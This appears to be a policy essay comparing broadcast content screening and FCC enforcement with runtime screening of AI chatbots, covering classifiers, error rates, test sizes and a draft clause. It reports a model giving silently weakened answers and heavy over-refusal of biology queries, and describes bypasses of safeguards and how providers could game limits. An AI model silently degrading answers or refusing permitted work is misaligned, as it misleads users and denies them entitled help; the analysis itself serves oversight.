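A radio phone-in has no script to approve in advance, so stations delay live talk by several seconds. The equipment stores the sound before sending it to the transmitter. An operator who hears something unacceptable presses a button, and the stored sound never goes out. The station pays the operator's wages, and listeners hear the programme slightly late.

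A delay works well for swearing, which the operator recognises at once, but badly for libel. If a caller says that the mayor takes bribes, the operator has a few seconds to decide whether that is true, and the safe choice is to cut the remark. The method also depends on someone paying attention, which KFAB's announcer was not doing when Richard Wood spoke in 1930.

### The FCC's notice about drug songs

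In March 1971 the FCC responded to complaints about songs that seemed to promote drugs. Its *Licensee Responsibility to Review Records Before Their Broadcast* (1971) required stations to find out the words of records before playing them and to ensure that someone in management knew them. A station might also have to make reasonable efforts to work out what the lyrics meant. Stations could decide whether to play a song, but a station that played songs seeming to promote drugs without checking them put its licence in question.

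Commissioner Robert E. Lee wrote that he hoped the notice would "discourage, if not eliminate" the playing of records that promoted drugs. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson dissented, asking why the FCC had ignored songs about drinking and how a station was supposed to know which lyrics tended to "glorify" drug use.

Five weeks later FCC staff gave broadcasters the names of 22 suspect songs that the Army had picked out. Stations circulated the names as a do-not-play list. Some stopped playing everything by certain artists, whatever the songs were about, and some fired announcers for playing suspect records.

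In April the FCC issued an order meant to calm things down. The agency disowned the list and said it was not banning any song. A station needed only a reasonable knowledge of what it played, which it could get by screening records first, listening as they went out, or considering complaints. For example, a doubtful record might air once, and staff who heard it could then ask a manager about it. But the FCC also repeated that a station could "jeopardize" its licence by failing in its responsibility.

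The Yale Broadcasting Company, which ran the station WYBC-FM, wrote a six-page plan to deal with drugs through news and public service programmes rather than by censoring music. The company asked the FCC whether this would satisfy the order. The FCC called the plan too abstract and declined to answer, so Yale went to court.

### What the judges made of it

A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FCC's order. Judge Wilkey (1973), in *Yale Broadcasting Company v. Federal Communications Commission*, found nothing new in the order, because since at least 1960 the FCC had held stations responsible for everything they aired. He reasoned that a station could not decide whether a programme served the public without knowing what was in it. He compared recorded music to canned food and said that a producer of pork and beans has to know what is in the can.

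Yale relied on *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court reversed a bookseller's conviction for selling an obscene book. The Court reasoned that booksellers required to examine every book would stock only those they had time to read. Wilkey answered that a station has at most 24 hours a day to fill, while a bookshop may hold thousands of hours of reading. He added that California had wanted to punish the bookseller, whereas the FCC wanted stations to make an informed choice. He thought no station realistically risked a penalty for misunderstanding an obscure lyric, and the FCC had just renewed Yale's own licence.

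Chief Judge David Bazelon wanted the full court to rehear the case, and argued that judges should look at the effect of the FCC's actions as well as their wording. He quoted Senate testimony in which the FCC's chairman, Dean Burch, said the FCC had not banned drug lyrics. When a senator then asked what he would do about a station whose songs promoted drug use, Burch said he would probably vote to take its licence away.

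The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 1973. Justice Douglas (1973), dissenting in *Yale Broadcasting Company v. Federal Communications Commission*, objected that the government could never close a newspaper for sympathising with people arrested over marijuana, and that broadcasters deserved the same protection. He argued that a publisher facing a bureau with that power could go to court before it acted, because the threat alone would restrain the publisher. Douglas also warned that the FCC might move on from songs to comedy, and then to news.

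Wilkey described the April order fairly, but Bazelon and Douglas gave a better account of what happened. Stations dropped records within weeks, even though the FCC punished nobody. Letting stations choose the lightest method of checking made little difference while an official could still take away their licences over the result.

To keep AI providers from being left without an answer, as Yale was when it wrote to the FCC, the law could let a provider submit its screening plan, require the regulator to accept or reject it by a deadline, and protect a provider that follows an accepted plan. Wilkey accepted that the FCC could not review the plans of more than 7,500 radio stations, but a regulator that supervised only the largest AI providers would have a manageable number to review.

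### Approving a writer instead of a script

Clearcast can approve an ad in advance because the file it approves is the one that goes on air. When a provider tests a model, the answers users will get don't exist yet, so approving a model is more like approving a writer than a script. A newspaper can learn how a reporter usually writes by reading her old articles and giving her a trial assignment, but her editor still reads each new story before it goes to print.

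Human editors could not review every answer a chatbot gives. An NBC editor reviewed about 200 ads a week, or one every 12 minutes in a 40-hour week. At that pace, reviewing a billion answers a day would take 25 million editors working eight hours each. Software has to do most of the checking, and people can review only samples and complaints.

Wilkey did not expect a station to know in advance what would be said in a panel discussion or a programme with audience participation. An AI answer is more like those programmes than like a record. But a provider shapes how its model answers, which a station does not do with its callers, so it is fair to ask the provider to test the result.

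### Tests before release

Testing before release can find harmful answers that a model gives often, and abilities so dangerous that the company should not release it at all. It is the only one of the three checks that can keep a model from the public entirely, and the main one available for models that people will download. The provider pays for the computing once per version, so a provider with many customers can spread the cost across them.

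Testing before release can lead to a restricted release as well as to approval or refusal. Anthropic used this kind of check in April 2026, when it gave an early model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a general release. Less than three months later, it released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards it considered adequate, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

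The harm from delay depends on how often the model changes. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, and version 5.1 was on general sale by September 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Version 5.2 followed on November 9. The gaps were about twelve and ten weeks, so a compulsory 90-day review would have lasted longer than either. A company could prepare one version while the regulator examined another, but customers would always be using an old one, and a repair to a faulty safeguard might be delayed too. Regulators could avoid delaying urgent repairs by adopting something like Clearcast's provisional clearance, which would let a provider release a repair at once and withdraw it if the full review went badly.

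These tests miss requests that no tester tried and changes that deployers make later. After the pharmacy chain adds its own instructions and product list, nobody has checked the chatbot its customers use unless the chain tests it too.

### Checks on requests and answers

Most filters that screen a model in use are classifiers, which score how likely a piece of text is to belong to some category, such as instructions for making a pathogen. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the text or handles it differently.

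Checking the request is the quickest method because it can stop the exchange before the main model runs. It can catch an explicit request for something dangerous, but it still cannot distinguish the nurse from the person in danger. It also cannot catch a bad answer to an innocent question, such as a voter's question about a candidate's criminal record.

Checking the answer can catch some of those cases, but a classifier that reads only the text cannot verify whether a criminal record is real. The system would have to look up court records, which takes longer and costs more.

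Fable 5 had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic set them cautiously, accepted that they would block some harmless requests, and expected them to act in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* explains that when the classifiers detect a possible high-risk use, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This is better for the user than a refusal, because a biology student, for example, still gets an answer, although perhaps a worse one.

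*Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 also gave deliberately weaker answers to questions about building the most advanced AI. A user can go elsewhere after a refusal, but may act on a weakened answer without realising that a better one existed. A rule that counts blocked answers should also count those the provider weakens or redirects, and should require the provider to tell the user when either happens.

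### Checking an answer as it appears

Most chatbots show an answer as the model writes it. If the model produces 50 tokens (fragments of text) a second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds, and a classifier that waits for the whole answer leaves the user with a blank screen for that time. A streaming check reads the answer as it grows. If the system holds back the newest 50 tokens, the user sees everything about a second late, and the classifier can stop a bad passage before it appears, as a human operator can during the delay on a broadcast phone-in.

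A one-second delay matters in a spoken conversation but much less with a slow model. *Behold Mythos!* lists a wait of 108 seconds before the first word from the June models.

The computing cost depends on the size of the classifier and how much text it rereads. Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens that Fable 5.1 read and $50 per million that it wrote. At those prices, an exchange with a 1,000-token request and a 500-token answer costs the customer 3.5 cents. The checking costs below are illustrative and assume that a small classifier costs $1 per million tokens it reads and a large one $10.

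| How the classifier checks the exchange | Tokens it reads | Cost | Addition to the 3.5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier reads the request and finished answer once | 1,500 | 0.15 cents | 4% |
| Small classifier rereads everything after every 50 tokens of the answer | 12,750 | 1.3 cents | 36% |
| Large classifier reads the request and finished answer once | 1,500 | 1.5 cents | 43% |

Engineers can avoid most of the cost in the second row by saving the classifier's earlier work, so that it reads only the new text each time. The cost in the third row is harder to avoid. A larger classifier may understand context better, but a law that in effect required one would raise prices for everybody, including users whose questions carry no risk.

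The main weakness of a streaming check is that it is applied to an unfinished answer. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot writes, "Some websites suggest doubling the dose. Never do this." A classifier may cut the answer off after the first sentence, so the user never sees the warning. The opposite mistake is to let through an answer that becomes harmful only at the end, after the user has read the rest. A radio operator has the same difficulty when a caller tells a long story about a crooked official and names him only in the last sentence.

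If the chatbot can also act, for instance by cancelling a prescription, the check has to finish before the action, because deleting the text afterwards does not restore the prescription.

### Review after complaints

Complaints can supply facts that no filter has. Brian Hood could point to the sentence that described him as a convicted criminal, and he knew it was false. Checking after a complaint takes little computing because the provider examines only the answers that people report. But it takes staff time, and it cannot prevent the harm done before anyone reads the complaint.

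Some of the worst answers draw no complaints. A person who wanted dangerous instructions and got them will keep quiet, and a person whom a chatbot defames in a stranger's private conversation may never find out. Television had an advantage because advertisers watch their rivals' ads, whereas no competitor sees a chatbot's private answers. ABC handled 91 challenges from competing advertisers in 1985 and more than twice as many the next year, and the networks often settled these disputes within six weeks.

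Review also needs a record of what the model wrote. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic made 30-day retention compulsory for all traffic on the two June models. A dispute as long as some of the networks' could outlast that period. Keeping everything for a year would help complainants, but the provider would also hold a year of other people's medical questions. A better rule would require the provider to save the relevant conversation as soon as a complaint arrives and let it delete the rest on schedule.

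A provider can also withdraw a model it hosts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) records that the company suspended access to both models on June 12, three days after launch. Withdrawal works immediately, but it removes the good answers along with the bad, so it suits a serious fault in the model better than one false sentence.

### Fewer safeguards for approved users

Unlike an AI provider, which can ask who the user is, a television station cannot see who is watching, so it considers when an ad will air. When an executive at NBC's New York station objected to a perfume ad, the network's chief ad censor let it through after learning that it would run late at night. Clearcast may likewise advise channels to show an ad only after 9 p.m.

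Anthropic does this by selling one model under two names. The public gets Fable, which has the classifiers, and approved organisations get Mythos, which has some of the classifiers removed. In June Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure, and it planned a similar scheme for biology researchers. Its existing partner programme had begun with about 50 organisations in April and was adding about 150 more. Anthropic kept the arrangement in November, when it invited organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for the less restricted version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

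Giving approved organisations wider access reduces over-blocking without loosening the filter for everyone. A hospital laboratory can get an answer about a toxin that the public model would block. But a nurse using a pharmacy's chatbot has no approved account, and neither does an independent researcher. The provider also decides which businesses get the more useful product, and some applicants may compete with it. An employee or someone who steals a password can misuse approved access, so the provider still has to keep records and be able to cut an organisation off.

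A law that allows this arrangement should require providers to publish their criteria, decide by a deadline and give reasons for any refusal. It also has to specify who is liable if an approved organisation's employee uses the model to do harm. If the provider is always liable, it will approve a few large institutions and turn everyone else away. The law could instead make the organisation liable, provided that the provider had checked the organisation's identity and purpose and acted on any warning about the account.

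## Setting limits on missed harm and over-blocking

American stations rarely had to weigh missed harm against over-blocking, because the law classified political ads by buyer. AI providers have no such classification, and a nurse and a person in danger may type the same question about sleeping pills. A screening rule therefore has to limit both errors across the same set of answers.

### Two error rates that pull against each other

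The missed-harm rate is the share of harmful answers that get past the screen. If a model writes 10,000 harmful answers and 500 reach users, the rate is 5%. The over-blocking rate is the share of harmless answers that the screen stops. Neither rate can be worked out from a single refusal rate, since a model that refuses 3% of requests may be refusing harmful requests or harmless ones. For that reason, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures the two separately.

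A provider can change the score at which its classifier blocks an answer, and a stricter setting blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. If a law punishes only missed harm, the provider can comply by blocking anything doubtful, or even every answer, and if it punishes only over-blocking, the provider can comply by switching the filter off. Section 315 works like an over-blocking limit of zero for candidates' ads, so WDAY aired Townley's accusation uncut.

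In June 2026, Anthropic came under pressure to reduce missed harm, but not over-blocking. Amazon researchers had reported a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, which led Anthropic to withdraw the model on June 12. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, because every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would flag more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic published how often the classifier blocks the bypass but not how many more harmless requests it flags, which is unsurprising because only the bypass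 had led to the model's withdrawal.

### Why most blocks are mistakes when harm is rare

Suppose a chatbot gives a billion answers a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. That makes 10,000 harmful answers and about 999,990,000 harmless ones. Suppose also that a filter catches 95% of the harmful answers. The table compares two illustrative over-blocking rates for this filter.

| Per day | Filter blocks 0.5% of harmless answers | Filter blocks 0.05% of harmless answers |
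|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers stopped | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Harmful answers missed | 500 | 500 |
| Harmless answers blocked | about 5 million | about 500,000 |
| Harmless answers blocked for each harmful one stopped | 526 | 53 |
| Share of all blocks that were correct | 0.19% | 1.9% |

At the 0.5% rate, the filter correctly allows 99.5% of harmless answers, yet more than 99.8% of its blocks are mistakes. Harmless answers are so much more common than harmful ones that the small share blocked by mistake far outnumbers the harmful answers blocked. Even if the rate were cut tenfold, about 98% of blocks would still be mistakes.

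The result depends heavily on how common harmful answers are, which nobody knows precisely. If 1 answer in 1,000 were harmful, the filter with the 0.5% rate would block only about five harmless answers for each harmful one it stopped. A filter blocks fewer harmless answers when the provider applies it only where harm is more likely, such as to accounts that have already asked for weapons instructions.

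Whether 526 mistakes are too many depends on what the filter stops. In the earlier liability example, a nurse valued an answer at $5. At that value, 526 wrongly blocked answers cost users $2,630. That loss is well worth accepting if the filter has stopped usable instructions for a nerve agent, but not if it has stopped a crude joke. A drafter should therefore set different limits for different kinds of content.

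The average also doesn't show which users are refused most. When the average is 0.5%, or one refusal in every 200 answers, people asking for recipes will hardly ever be refused, while nurses, security engineers and biology students will be refused far more often. An over-blocking limit therefore needs to apply to each sensitive subject as well as to the whole service.

### How much a clean test proves

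A provider that runs 1,000 test requests without a harmful answer can conclude only that its model's failure rate is probably below 0.3%. If each request has a chance *p* of producing a harmful answer, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers commonly accept a 5% risk of passing a model that fails too often. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives *p* as roughly 3 divided by *n*, which is 0.3% for 1,000 requests. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3% would pass the test about one time in 20 and would give about 3 million harmful answers across a billion similar requests.

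Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 474,000 in total to support the same claim. Software can send that many requests, but the answers also need grading. A grading model that mislabels 1 in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful would raise 30 false alarms in 300,000 trials, and people would have to check them.

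These figures also hold only for requests like the ones in the test. Someone who wants a dangerous answer will choose the request most likely to work and rephrase it after each refusal. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reported that four leading chatbots had supplied information for hypothetical attacks despite their safety refusals.

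Sampling real answers after release does not solve the problem either. In the example, about 995 million answers reach users and 500 of them are harmful, or about one in 2 million. An auditor who read 100,000 randomly chosen answers a day would find a harmful one roughly every 20 days. Over-blocking is far easier to measure. If 0.5% of harmless requests are blocked, a sample of 10,000 should contain about 50 blocks, and the estimated rate would have a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. A rule should therefore require missed harm to be measured with requests written to provoke harmful answers, and over-blocking with samples of ordinary use.

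### China's two-sided standard

China already has a rule that limits both missed harm and over-blocking. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect in November 2025. Providers must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously induce illegal or "unhealthy" content, and "all other questions shall be answered". An appendix sets out three banks of test questions, which the provider or tester should update at least once a month.

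| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for human checking and 1,000 for checking by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

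The 90% mark is a requirement in the main text, while the 95% and 5% marks appear only in an appendix "for reference". The T in the standard's number also means it is recommended, not compulsory. But the government intends it to support the registration of services that could sway public opinion, so those providers have a strong reason to meet it. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures were, given fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

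The pass marks are fairly loose. A model can pass with bad answers to 100 of 1,000 questions and wrong refusals on 15 (5%) of the 300 questions it should answer. With a sample of only 300, the result also depends a good deal on luck. A model that wrongly refuses 7% of these questions would pass about one time in ten, and one that refuses 4% would fail about one time in seven. Larger samples would fix this sampling problem at little cost.

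Who writes the questions matters more than the pass marks, because a provider that writes its own can choose ones its model already handles well. The instructions for building the question banks do not specify who should write them. The standard is meant for providers' own use and as a reference for regulators and outside evaluators, so any of them might write the questions. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

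The list of risks is openly political. Alongside terrorism and pornography, it includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the "national image" and undermining social stability. The questions a model should not refuse must also cover China's system, image, history and "heroic martyrs". A chatbot therefore cannot pass by avoiding those subjects, but an answer that harms the national image counts as a failure. A limit on refusals would normally protect users, but here it pushes the model to give an approved answer where it might otherwise have given none.

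The same method would work with a different list, and a democratic government could misuse it too. The best safeguard is to require models to answer questions that call for criticism of those in power. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (July 2026) described a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders. A question bank could detect such refusals if it contained requests to criticise named officials, including members of the government that passed the law.

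### What recent tests of wrongful refusal measure

Researchers have tested for over-refusal for several years by asking models harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Two common sets of these questions are XSTest and OR-Bench. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 214 safe prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench, covering ten sensitive categories. It counted both direct and indirect refusals, so a model could not improve its score by declining politely.

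*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on prompts from ten public collections and found the classic over-refusal sets "close to saturated", meaning they are now so easy that they measure little. If a law based its limit on one of these sets, most new models could meet it while still refusing to help biologists.

Specialist tests are harder to use for setting limits. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on 141 biology research prompts. It also included 15 prompts that a model should refuse at least 95% of the time, so that a model could not score well by answering everything. Fifteen prompts are enough to expose a model with no safeguards, but too few to reliably distinguish a 95% refusal rate from a 90% one.

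How often Claude Fable 5's safeguards act depends heavily on the questions asked. At launch, Anthropic reported that they acted in under 5% of sessions. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw them act on roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. All three figures can be correct, because biology questions make up a much smaller share of average use than of a biology test. The figures count every time the safeguards acted, whether or not they should have.

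Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose to launch the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with expert advice and retrained the filter. In the company's tests, the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. It still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional drug developers gained little.

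The August update shows that over-blocking can fall a lot with the filter still on. But Anthropic reported only that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use requests (those with both good and bad uses). Without missed-harm rates from before and after the update, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from a more lenient one.

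### Error rates and costs of output classifiers

Filters for a narrow subject can do much better. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described an Anthropic system that screened requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, an increase that Anthropic said was not statistically significant. It also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

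A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four systems designed to block help with the same weapons. They paid people to attack each system and counted the serious bypasses, meaning methods that worked on more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost, with the previous generation at 100 | Share of real queries refused | Serious bypasses found |
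|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The final system needs little extra computing because its first check reuses calculations that the main model has already made, and only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to a separate classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a total of roughly 1% extra computing. The computing required is therefore a much weaker objection to runtime screening than it was in 2025, at least for a company that runs its own model and has the engineers to build such a system.

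The evidence on missed harm is weaker than it appears in the table, and it rests on far less data than the refusal rates. One bypass in 198,000 attempts is a rate of about 5 per million, but by the reasoning used in the sample-size calculation, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 24 per million, which is worse than the 19 per million found for the previous generation. Even that range is rough, because attempts by people who learn from their failures are not independent trials.

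Anthropic's announcement calls the 0.05% figure the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, harmful or not. The rate of wrongful refusals should therefore be no higher than about 0.05%. The figure also covers only one subject. A law that listed ten kinds of harmful content might require ten such filters, and if they rarely flagged the same queries, together they would refuse about 0.5%. The increase from 0.05% to 0.5% is the difference between the two columns of the illustrative table, or 4.5 million more blocked answers a day.

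### A sample clause

The percentages in this draft are illustrative. Schedule A would list the harmful content, such as instructions for chemical weapons. Schedule B would list subjects to protect from over-blocking, such as medicine, computer security, elections and criticism of public officials.

1. For each kind of content in Schedule A, the provider's system shall give a harmful answer to no more than 2% of requests in a test. An independent assessor shall write the test and keep its questions secret.
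2. The system shall not refuse, cut short, weaken or redirect more than 0.1% of harmless requests in a random sample of ordinary use, or more than 3% of harmless requests on any subject in Schedule B. The assessor shall decide which requests were harmless.
3. The provider shall tell users when it does any of these things, and let them ask a person to review the decision within three working days. If the decision was wrong, the provider shall supply the full answer and record an error.
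4. The provider shall publish both error rates for each version of its system every three months, with the sample sizes and the number and results of appeals. The assessor shall verify the figures.

For the worst content in Schedule A, 2% is probably too high, and the legislature could set a lower figure if it also paid for a larger test. The clause also lets an assessor read some users' questions, so the provider should remove names and other identifying details first.

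### How a provider could game each part

The easiest way for a provider to beat a harm test is to train its model on the questions. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder, as does replacing them often, which the Chinese standard requires every month. A provider might also recognise the assessor's account and apply a stricter filter to it, so the assessor should send its requests through ordinary accounts. These precautions don't help if the provider can choose an assessor who asks easy questions.

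The over-blocking limit is easier to game. A provider could meet the 0.1% limit by attracting many harmless requests, such as tidying up emails, while refusing most questions about toxicology. The separate limit for each subject is meant to prevent this. A provider could also get round the limit with half-refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale, from a full answer to a reply that scolds the user or ends the conversation, and gives hedged or incomplete help its own score. Counting methods can also miss refusals. *RefusalBench* searches the first 600 characters of a reply for refusal phrases, so it might not count a refusal that follows three polite paragraphs.

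Silent weakening is harder to catch. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that Fable 5's hidden weakening of answers about AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic soon made the safeguard visible. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes the company's explanation that hidden safeguards could be narrower and produce "very few false positives" but were "the wrong tradeoff". The explanation is plausible, and it makes a limit on over-blocking harder to draft, because a provider could truthfully report less over-blocking by hiding more of it. An assessor could look for this by comparing the public model's answers with those of a version without the safeguard.

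A provider could also lower its error rate by changing what counts as an error. Anthropic describes false positives as uses that a classifier "is not intended to block", so a company using that definition could report fewer false positives by deciding to block more. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign, and acknowledges blocking a large fraction of those it considers low-risk. Under its definitions, blocking a professional security tester who did nothing wrong may be deliberate, and so not a false positive. The clause therefore lets the assessor decide what was harmless.

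Appeals could fail if providers take too long to decide them. The Chinese standard requires a channel for complaints and a time limit for handling them, but the provider sets the limit. A nurse who appeals a blocked answer and gets it three days later has already finished her shift, so appeals mostly help later users by exposing mistakes. A provider could also hide the appeal button, or clear its backlog by approving every request, including those from people who want to make weapons. Counting late decisions as errors would discourage delay, and the assessor could check a sample of approvals.

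The appeal duty would also make over-blocking expensive. If 1% of wrongly blocked users in the illustrative example appealed, an over-blocking rate of 0.05% would produce 5,000 appeals a day. If each appeal took 12 minutes, the pace of NBC's ad reviewers, the provider would need 125 people working eight-hour days. An over-blocking rate of 0.5% would require 1,250 people.

Published rates can mislead even when every number is accurate. Anthropic described its 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 2025 rate of 0.38%. The new rate was about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the previous generation. The law should fix the unit and the baseline, so that a provider cannot report a rate per session in one quarter and per query in the next. It should also restrict the most detailed missed-harm results to the provider, the assessor and the regulator, because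 publishing the filter's weak spots would help the people it is meant to stop.

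## Choosing who enforces the duty and with what sanction

A limit on missed harm or over-blocking matters only if somebody can penalise a provider for exceeding it. In broadcasting, the FCC was mainly responsible for enforcement, and its heaviest penalty was refusing to renew a station's licence. The FCC seldom used this power, but stations chose programmes with it in mind. In 2026, CBS and ABC put interviews with a Senate candidate online instead of broadcasting them, although the FCC had not penalised either network for such an interview.

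### Why a rarely used power still changes programmes

A station that loses its licence has no business left, so even a tiny risk can outweigh the profit from one programme. Suppose a licence is worth $200 million and an interview brings in $50,000 of advertising. A station that cares only about money will drop the interview if airing it adds more than one chance in 4,000 of losing the licence. This risk helps explain why stations worried about an agency that renewed almost every licence.

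An official can raise that fear without opening a case. During the dispute over drug songs, Chairman Burch only had to tell senators how he would probably vote. *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* (Terry and Ugland, 2026) notes that Carr threatened to revoke the licences of broadcasters that aired false or "hoax" coverage of the war in Iran. Station owners also need the FCC's approval to buy and sell stations, so even an owner sure of renewal has a reason to keep the chairman happy.

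The power also has legitimate uses. A modest fine would probably not have changed WLBT, the Mississippi station that shut out Black speakers, though the FCC acted only because a court forced it to.

### How WXUR lost its licence

The FCC did use the power against WXUR, a conservative religious station in Media, Pennsylvania. Faith Theological Seminary agreed to buy the station in 1964. The seminary's board president, Carl McIntire, was a radio preacher who had just lost his only outlet in the Philadelphia area. About fifteen community groups objected that he would air only one side. The seminary promised to treat all faiths equally and to run a weekly discussion programme called Interfaith Forum. The FCC approved the sale in March 1965 because it could not choose between applicants by their politics, but it warned the new owners to obey the fairness doctrine.

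Within nine days of taking over, the owners had added seven political programmes that were not in their application, mostly in place of entertainment. The station's manager, John H. Norris, called them the "Hate Clubs of the Air". Interfaith Forum did not air for seven months, and then it featured people from the seminary interviewing each other. Nobody checked tapes before they aired. Norris testified that doing so would be censorship, and the station also said its staff was too small.

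Nineteen parties opposed the renewal of WXUR's licence in 1966. After hearings that filled nearly 8,000 pages, the FCC's examiner recommended renewing the licence and using fines to punish any future violations. In 1970 the commissioners overruled him. They found that WXUR had broken the fairness doctrine, ignored the personal attack rule and misrepresented its programme plans, and said that any one of these was enough to refuse renewal.

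The station lost its appeal in *Brandywine-Main Line Radio, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 1972), but the three judges did not agree on why. Judge Tamm accepted all of the FCC's grounds. He rejected the argument about staff, saying that a station needs someone to protect listeners just as it needs an engineer. Judge Wright relied only on the finding that the owners had deceived the FCC about their programmes. Chief Judge Bazelon at first agreed with Wright but dissented six weeks later. Only the deception ground had a majority, so the case did not settle whether a station could lose its licence for unbalanced programmes alone.

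Bazelon objected that the FCC had silenced a station that aired a lot of argument, under a rule meant to increase debate. He thought even an order to comply would have done damage, because a small station could not afford to monitor every issue and would have discussed fewer of them. He wanted the FCC to examine whether the doctrine still served its purpose.

An AI law could penalise providers for deceiving the regulator, the ground on which the judges agreed. If a provider falsely tells a regulator that it tests for weapons instructions, the regulator can prove the lie without judging any of the model's answers. But Tamm thought WXUR's owners had lied because they feared that the truth about their programmes would cost them the licence. A regulator should therefore ask providers only about matters on which the regulator may lawfully act, and should not ask, for example, what a model will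 tell users about abortion.

### The talk-show notice and Colbert's interview

The recent disputes began in September 2025 with the comedian Jimmy Kimmel's monologue about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr said of possible action against ABC that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". Two owners of ABC stations dropped Kimmel's show, and ABC suspended it. The next day Carr suggested that the FCC look into whether ABC's daytime talk show *The View* still qualified as news.

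An interview with a candidate triggers the equal opportunities rule unless it qualifies as a "bona fide news interview". The FCC had read that exemption generously. According to *Brendan Carr Has a Point About the Equal Time Rule* (Columbus, 2026), it covered Jerry Springer's talk show and the radio host Howard Stern, and in 2006 the FCC applied it to Jay Leno's interview with Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger a month before an election.

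On January 21, 2026, the FCC told television stations in a notice not to assume that every talk show was exempt. It said that each exemption applied only to the programme that had asked for it, and that a programme "motivated by partisan purposes" would not qualify. The agency also said it had seen no evidence that any current late-night or daytime talk show qualified.

Less than four weeks later, Stephen Colbert told viewers that CBS had forbidden him to broadcast an interview with James Talarico, then seeking the Democratic nomination for the Senate in Texas. CBS disputed this, saying it had warned the show that the interview could trigger the rule and had offered ways to give the other candidates time, but that the show had chosen to put the interview online. On either account, the interview was not broadcast on television, although the FCC had not yet ruled on Colbert's show.

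Complying might have required little of CBS. When Kamala Harris appeared on *Saturday Night Live* just before the 2024 election, NBC stations gave Donald Trump's campaign two free one-minute ads. But CBS's owner, Paramount, was trying to buy Warner Bros. Discovery and needed regulators to approve the deal. Nobody outside the company can tell how much that influenced its lawyers' advice, which is one reason to keep an agency's different powers over the same company separate.

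### Was the notice fair?

Columbus makes the best case for the notice, though he served in the Obama administration and thinks Carr may be acting in bad faith. The statute requires equal opportunities unless an exemption applies, and an ordinary talk show does not obviously qualify as an exempt news interview. The FCC has long applied a test from the 1959 legislative history, under which a programme must choose its guests for their news value and not to help a candidate. Columbus counted 30 appearances by current or former candidates on Colbert's show in 2025 and 2026, all but one by Democrats. The exception was a Republican who had endorsed Harris. On *The View* the count was 31 Democrats to four Republicans.

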